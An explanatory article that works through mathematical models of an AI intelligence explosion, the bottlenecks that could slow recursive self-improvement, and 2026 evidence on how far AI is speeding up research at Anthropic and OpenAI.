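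The substitution assumes that no human labour remains in the loop. While people still do part of the work, a 1% improvement in the software adds less than 1% to the effective research workforce, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying the strengths of the successive links in the loop. If a 1% rise in A added only 0.5% to effective labour, the system with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would have n = 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. Its growth rate would fall over time, although the same system would run away under full automation. With these values, growth accelerates only if a 1% rise in A adds more than two-thirds of a percent to effective labour. A company could therefore see AI contribute a great deal to its research without observing self-sustaining acceleration, and it could not infer from this what complete automation would bring.

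### Two cases worked through

Suppose that AI has taken over all the research and that the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The total time is the sum of a geometric series:

6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + 4.0 + ... = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 46 months

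Swapping the two values lowers r from 1.5 to about 0.67. The factor becomes 2^(0.2), or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last and the total time grows without limit. The table shows the time elapsed since the start, with the steady case between the other two.

| Improvement in A | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (r ≈ 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
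| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 1,024 times | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| About a million times | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| Infinite | 46 months | Never | Never |

For the first year the three cases are hard to tell apart. After two doublings, less than two months separates the fastest from the slowest, and any measurement of that gap would rely on rough estimates of software quality. Yet the slowest case takes about half a century to reach what the fastest reaches in three and a half years. Ord makes the more general point that near the borderline the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences, while the available measurements are noisy.

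The 46-month date is also less informative than it looks, because the growth rate in the runaway case does not reach ten times its initial value until about month 42, by which time A has risen 100,000-fold. If the software runs out of possible improvements before then, growth never becomes that fast. With a wider gap between λ and β, the tenfold speed-up would come after a much smaller improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to values estimated from data. There the gap is about twice as wide, and the tenfold speed-up comes much sooner.

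The ratio r = λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. A system with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 also has r = 1.5, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last, and the system takes about 90 months to blow up.

An r below 1 also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. Suppose automation suddenly multiplied research labour by a thousand. With λ = 0.4, progress would at first be about 16 times faster. With β = 0.6 it would then slow down, but on these equations A would improve a millionfold before the pace returned to its level under human researchers. This calculation is somewhat suspect because it takes a value of λ that might hold for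 modest changes in staff and applies it to a thousandfold increase.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) objects to treating λ as constant, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Trammell proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort people or machines can usefully apply at once, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise it. If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough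 to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and the acceleration ends. In his model, r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient, and nobody has measured which of these cases applies.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^n, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces kA^n with an arbitrary function f(A), so that the speed of progress can depend on the level of A in any way at all. The time needed for each small gain is then that gain divided by f(A), and the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

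t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must stay positive throughout, or growth would stop before A reached infinity. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral equals 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and growth is only exponential.

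The function f(A) = A log A lies between these. It rises faster than A, so the percentage growth rate increases without limit, but the integral is still infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is doubly exponential, A = A₀ raised to the power e^t, which means that the number of digits in A grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a series whose sum has no limit, whereas in the runaway case they fell by a fixed percentage and added up to 46 months.

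Ord gives an example of how growth between exponential and singular could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, had reached the same formula years earlier. He preferred it because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, so he doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord concedes that in smooth equations the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, since slightly more duplicated effort or difficulty would push a system out of it. The zone is still important because AI does not improve smoothly.

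### Generation time

AI improves in rounds, because a new system can help design the next one only after it has been trained. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Smooth equations leave it out, because they treat each gain as if it immediately began to produce further gains.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can have taken place by any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite, however fast the gains grow. For a true singularity, the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The gains must also add up without limit, which they can do even while getting smaller from round to round. Ord proves that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient,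 and that exceeding one cannot make up for falling short on the other. If the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as long, and so on, there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by an astronomical number. If the rounds shorten slightly faster than that, small, shrinking gains can be enough. Chalmers's ever-faster programmers meet both conditions. Ord credits the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

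In the first worked case, the exponent is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months. If the gains take effect only once every three months, roughly the length of a training run, A no longer becomes infinite at any date. At month 48, two months after the smooth model reaches infinity, A is about 27,000 times its starting level. It still grows faster than any exponential, with the gain per round rising from 40% in the first round to 240% in the sixteenth.

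Doubling time, the more familiar measure, can obscure this. If A doubles once in the first three-month round, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, the average doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days within a year and continues toward zero, but the generation time does not change. Similarly, someone who saw monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might conclude that a singularity was approaching, yet a system that continued this way would be finite in every month. Ord suggests that regulators might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

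Ord's examples of how long a round of improvement takes range from decades for a new generation of chip-making technology, through months for the main training of a model, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. A system could repeat these software changes very quickly, but it would probably soon exhaust what it could gain without altering the model itself. Ord therefore expects each loop to have a minimum round length. He finds it plausible that exponential progress at human speed would give way to faster-than-exponential growth while automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the possible improvements ran out. Only the faster-than-exponential phase would look like the runaway case in the table.

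This result weakens the case for a singularity in the strict sense but does little to weaken the case for concern, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

### What the equations leave out

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes A will reach infinity. Von Foerster did not believe population would either; Time reported that he used his equation to get attention for a problem. A model with a singularity must stop being accurate before the date of the singularity. Chan and colleagues say explicitly that r must eventually fall below 1 because of physical and computational limits. A proponent only needs the curve to fit for a while, and a short while may be enough, since A changes so much near the end. In the first worked case, every improvement beyond the first thousandfold comes in the last 11 months before the blow-up.

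Some of the disagreement is avoidable because it comes from terminology. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and by that definition the sceptics are certainly right. They call the realistic possibility self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. They say it can be temporary, because λ, β and the other strengths in the loop may change. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Given Ord's result, the six-year figure is better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a date.

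A more serious gap is that A in these models usually measures efficiency, for instance how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Doubling efficiency yields twice as many researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more exactly, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, but he admits that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Chan and colleagues consider a version in which A stands for the efficiency of training, so that progress yields more capable systems instead of more copies. To model how this progress feeds back into research, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could overstate or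 understate the effect. If a vast number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, for example, gains in capability are worth more than the model allows.

Replacing A with intelligence itself would raise the problem of scale that Chalmers and Thorstad ran into, though Ord's analysis helps a little. Progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale, so whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Whether it reaches infinity in finite time does not depend on that choice, since a quantity and its logarithm become infinite together. But this holds only for scales with no upper limit. Suppose one engineer measures an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake, and another by the percentage of tasks it gets right. When the system becomes perfectly reliable at those tasks, the first measure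 becomes infinite, while the second reaches only 100%.

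## What could slow the feedback loop

In the equations above, fully automated research speeds up if r is above 1 and only the supply of researchers limits it. Both conditions are open to doubt. Good ideas may become scarce faster than AI can multiply researchers, and research also needs chips, data, human judgement and time. Chan and colleagues reviewed these obstacles in September 2026 and concluded that automation could plausibly overcome them, though the evidence was limited, sometimes mixed and in places only indirect.

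### Diminishing returns

The best-known estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress, such as how fast the computing power needed for a given performance falls. The central values of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, lies wholly above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two fields it starts at 0.38 and 0.73.

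Ho and Whitfill point out obvious flaws in the data. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher. For the results of research, they had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that progress was constant. Chan and colleagues mention a bias in the other direction. Computing power grew very fast in the same years, and some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on it. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

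Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on, which probably makes the result too low.

Chan and colleagues used the first set of estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, the central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

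The 17-month estimate is less certain than r because it also depends on λ. With λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep the figure below two. Ho and Whitfill call exponents of this size unrealistic and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. With the same r but λ = 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. It would also require software about a million times as efficient as at the start, instead of about 360 times, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

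The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also showed that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. But ideas getting harder to find doesn't contradict Ho and Whitfill, whose β of 1.01 means that each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve. Progress can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. The rising cost is also ambiguous evidence, because it depends on the unit used to measure progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for AI systems, each extra point takes about 17% more computing power than the last, and would do so even if r were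 well above 1.

The disagreement over r would shrink if companies published how fast their algorithms improve and how fast their research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold annual progress across the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, the lower estimate implies an r of about 1.1 and the higher an r of about 2.1. Better data on training since 2024 could therefore do more to settle the disagreement than a more elaborate model of the feedback loop.

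Diminishing returns might apply only within each approach to AI, so that a new approach would make easy discoveries available again. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts this possibility but doubts that current systems will be as good at inventing new approaches as they are at exploiting existing ones.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which ties up chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. If the number of chips stayed fixed, millions of AI systems doing research would have to share the chips that a few thousand people already keep busy.

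How much a limited supply of chips slows AI researchers depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill model a middle case, in which adding researchers always helps, but helps less if the number of chips doesn't grow too. They start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries and, after adjustments, estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the remaining third can grow, so r must be divided by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop dies out.

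In a harsher case, the shortage of chips sets an absolute limit on how fast software can improve. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a formula that economists often use for inputs that need each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would rule out a runaway explosion but still bring ten years of progress in four months.

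In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to study whether people and chips can replace each other, and got opposite answers under different assumptions about experiments. When they simply counted computing power, they found that labour and computing power were substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, they found that the two were strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

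How much a shortage of computing power slows research depends on whether researchers need raw computing power or experiments that grow with the largest training runs. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as three years ago, and its largest training run has also grown tenfold. Its researchers have ten times as much raw computing power, but if they need experiments a tenth the size of the largest run, they can do no more of them than before. Better algorithms then don't relieve the shortage by themselves, because they make the largest run and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments must grow along with frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible.

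A commenter on the post about compute bottlenecks argued that the ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which the simple formula would not predict. The author accepted this objection to the simple formula, but thought it was weaker against a version that counts near-frontier experiments.

There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on the scale of computing. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, this kind of progress might soon stall. But researchers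 may have favoured algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for other kinds.

Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs to large ones. A larger workforce might get around the bottleneck by doing this better, by running experiments with less computing power, or by finding improvements that need no experiments. To test this, Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing whether the methods that work best in small runs still work best in large ones, though only a company with a frontier-sized cluster can do this in full. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice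 the chips, or both.

### Training data and feedback from the world

Language models have learned mostly from human writing, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this limit by having a model attempt a problem many times, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the attempts that succeed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research can improve in the same way because its results are also easy to check.

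When an AI agent rewrites code to make a model run faster, a test shows within minutes whether it succeeded. A new architecture (the basic design of a model) takes much more computing power to judge, since its value may show only in a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with work like code optimization than with work like architecture design.

People disagree more sharply about skills that have never been written down. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience, such as choosing promising experiments or running enormous computing clusters. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks, it would take months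 to gather enough data, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen the take-off by several years. The same problem exists in software, although TSMC is a poor example for a software explosion, which needs no new chips. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts and that hurrying it produces "slop".

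Davidson replies that the shortage reflects how inefficiently current AI learns. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, from a tiny fraction of the data a self-driving car needs, so a far better learning method must be possible. Automated researchers might find it, and an AI that could learn law or drug discovery quickly would not need a vast new collection of examples for each field. But the teenager's example doesn't show that researchers can find the method within months, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at developing new methods.

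A data shortage might also restrict an explosion to certain fields without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues model a narrow acceleration in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms, and probably at mathematics and coding, but improves much more slowly at less orderly work. Patel similarly expects AI to become good at AI research by practicing on problems with checkable answers, but according to Transformer he also suspects that models will need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every other field.

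Researchers could separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms by training models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data, then comparing how much each change accounts for the improvement. Ho and Whitfill say that a large role for data could make a software explosion less likely. It would not rule one out, since AI can filter data, write new problems and build training environments. Davidson and Reed disagree about how well learning transfers. Researchers could test this by training a system entirely on digital tasks and measuring how many human examples it needs in a field it has never practised.

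### Tasks that resist automation

The few tasks that AI cannot do would limit the speed of the whole process, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that once AI does 95% of the work, taste, creativity or plain bureaucracy could be the limiting 5%. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The same article notes that designing algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it, so any list of tasks that AI cannot do may soon be out of date.

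In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress. A simplified example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

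Simulations by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which include both software and hardware research, show that an intelligence explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar conclusion for software alone. In this model, AI must both become capable of more research tasks and become more efficient at those it can already do, and neither kind of progress can replace the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably rising fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency gains are right at the borderline.

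Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will constrain progress. Companies could collect such data by recording how long each research project waits for a human decision or skill, and whether that wait gets shorter with each new model. If a few tasks took up a growing share of project time while the others got faster, those few would be a bottleneck.

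### Processes that take fixed time

Adding researchers doesn't make a three-month training run finish sooner. The minimum round length that Ord describes still allows a tenfold speed-up, but it is a problem for the 17-month calculation, in which the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. At that pace, efficiency would double six times during a three-month run. The AI researchers could not benefit from most of those gains until somebody had built them into a working system.

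Developers can shorten the wait for a better model by improving an existing one after its main training, or by using better algorithms to train faster. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that training runs and experiments could become progressively shorter as efficiency rises, allowing progress to keep accelerating. However, developers have to trade speed against quality. A company whose training becomes twice as efficient can reach the same capability in half the time, train for as long as before and get a better model, or divide the gain between the two.

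Nobody has direct evidence on how far either method can go. Internal company records would help if they showed how much of each year's improvement comes from adjustments after the main training, and how long it takes to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If that time is falling quickly, three months is only the training time companies choose while they are able to wait.

### Why the estimates disagree

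In September 2026 the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He attributes this to diminishing returns at every step, which he thinks would remain even if AI did all the research and coding. He also cites OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, on which its models were much less reliable without help than public benchmarks suggest. That record shows how far AI was from doing the research alone, but it is weak evidence about whether progress would accelerate once AI could.

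Cunningham and colleagues made a similar estimate and got a smaller gap. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. They also estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time its effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after an improvement of about 16 points, or 9% per point. On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs.

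Small changes in the inputs change this result a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%, and the loop would need to be about three and a half times stronger, which is close to the lower end of Naam's range. If the gain was fourfold but the return of 1 is replaced with Ho and Whitfill's central values, the required increase falls to between 13% and 8% per point. At the most favourable of these values, the 9% per point implied by a fourfold gain would already be enough. The average may also understate the loop's current strength, since each point has probably become more valuable as models have learned to do more of the research. A randomised trial could settle much of this by giving research teams models of different strength and measuring how much more they achieve with the better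 ones.

Naam also disagrees with Chan and colleagues about how much additional AI researchers would help. Their calculation treats twice as many AI researchers as twice the research effort, which, with their high λ, more than doubles the speed. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* cites experiments in which more agents solved many problems faster but added less and less on harder ones. He concedes that there are fewer such experiments than he would like, and they used current models. Their relevance also depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from a few hard insights or from many modest improvements, where speed matters most. Researchers could test how much extra agents help by giving groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same unsolved research problem and the same chips for experiments.

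| Estimate | Who does the research | What limits it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI alone | Diminishing returns only | Ten times faster within about 1.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, with fixed chips | AI alone | Diminishing returns and computing power | r of about 0.4 to 0.6, so progress slows down |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People with AI assistance | Diminishing returns and a limited contribution from AI | About 60% of the strength needed |
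| Naam | People with AI now, AI alone later | Diminishing returns at every step | 10% to 20% of the strength needed |

The first two rows use the same estimates of r and differ only in how they treat chips. The third describes the loop as it worked up to 2026, so it could be right even if progress would accelerate after full automation. To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran repeated simulations with varied inputs, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Most of the data needed to estimate that rate precisely are inside the companies that build the models.

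## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these data, and in November outside investigators reported on what they had seen inside Anthropic. Anthropic employees judged that AI made them about twelve times as productive, while the investigators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The employees probably exaggerated, but that explains only part of the gap, because researchers can do far more work without their models improving at the same rate.

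### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. This doesn't show how much more useful software Anthropic gets. In July METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, listed reasons why the amount of code can be a misleading measure. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may also produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

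Anthropic's other figure comes closer to measuring full automation. Between March and August 2026, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. That is a very fast rise, but this work may account for less than a quarter of the value, since the decisions that the rest of the research depends on may all be in the other three-quarters.

OpenAI counts how often its agents succeed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, agents working alone in October completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, as these rates from OpenAI and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют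 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) show:

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not come only from better models. The rise could overstate the models' improvement if people have learned which tasks suit an agent, or understate it if they have started to give it harder ones.

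How much time an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a success rate of 23%, handing the task over saves about 6% of the person's time. At 46%, it saves about 29%. On these assumptions, doubling the success rate turned agents from a marginal help into a substantial one, although they still failed more often than they succeeded.

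By October, agents were also working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per OpenAI researcher each day, eleven times as much as in May. This figure measures effort and cost more than results. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), called such indicators easy to gather but hard to interpret. Researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, for instance, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

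### Choosing what to try

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to pick experiments that will prove worth running. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who worked on the main phase of training had developed some ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had contributed important ones. Another researcher claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident this would last.

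Some evidence already suggests that humans' advantage in research judgement may not last. Chan and colleagues cite findings that, in some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This matters more than another rise in the share of code written by AI, because sceptics expected this part of research to resist automation, and because choosing experiments well saves scarce computing power. But AI systems may not do as well on the decisions that matter most to a leading company, such as whether a method that works in small runs should be used in a training run that takes months. OpenAI's researchers may therefore be right that they still have better judgement about their own projects.

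### Why 80% of the code is not a fivefold speed-up

AI that writes 80% of the code can speed up research by much less than five times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten days, five to write the code and five to run the experiments, and AI can't shorten the experiments. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, the coding takes one day and the project takes six, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If somebody also has to spend a day checking the AI's code, the project takes seven days and the speed-up falls to about 1.4. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody had to check it, the experiments would still take five days, so the speed-up could not exceed two.

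The example resembles what OpenAI describes. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, coding agents cut the time researchers needed to test experimental tools from several days to one day. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks as automation advances.

The example is too pessimistic because a researcher with several agents can start a second project while the first experiment runs. The number of projects finished each month may therefore rise more than the speed of any one project, as long as there are enough chips for both. AI could also shorten the experiments by choosing them better. If better choices halved the five days of experiments, the project would take 3.5 days and the speed-up would be about 2.9, a larger gain than from automating the last fifth of the code.

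For a whole company, computing power corresponds to the experiments in this example. METR guessed in July that Anthropic's researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the company's overall R&D speed. So it matters how productive they really are, but the evidence on that is poor.

The best controlled evidence comes from programmers outside the AI companies. In trials that METR reviewed in February 2026, open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with early-2025 AI than without it. When some of the same developers took part again later that year, they needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers needed about 4% less. Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. They may also understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were more likely to be missing.

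AI companies' own figures come mostly from asking their staff. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring of 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues thought was too high. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, put the true gain at roughly 1.55x, with low confidence, and suspected that well-informed employees would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. By October the self-reported gain at Anthropic had reached twelvefold. That figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little thought, and one person's gain is not the company's. METR had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it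 framed its questions.

OpenAI asked a better question, because it made researchers consider what they would give up, though only hypothetically. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep its coding agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents can do as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). That is close to Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic and far below twelve.

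### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR avoided much of this difficulty by starting from research results. It examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and on 5 November published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement).

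The measured part of this estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher because it includes a few very recent models that Anthropic had not released and outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three of them, whose training finished between July and October.

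In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump in performance with Anthropic's model Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not sustain. METR, which had access to the records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This was the most useful explanation to rule out, but it is still unclear whether people or AI found the better methods.

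METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It based this guess on about 15 interviews with key staff, internal surveys, documents on what AI had contributed by itself, and records that attributed progress to particular employees. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told the investigators that AI mainly assisted people and seldom made fully autonomous contributions. METR submitted about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the 80% is an informed judgement about data that nobody else can examine. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could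 show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

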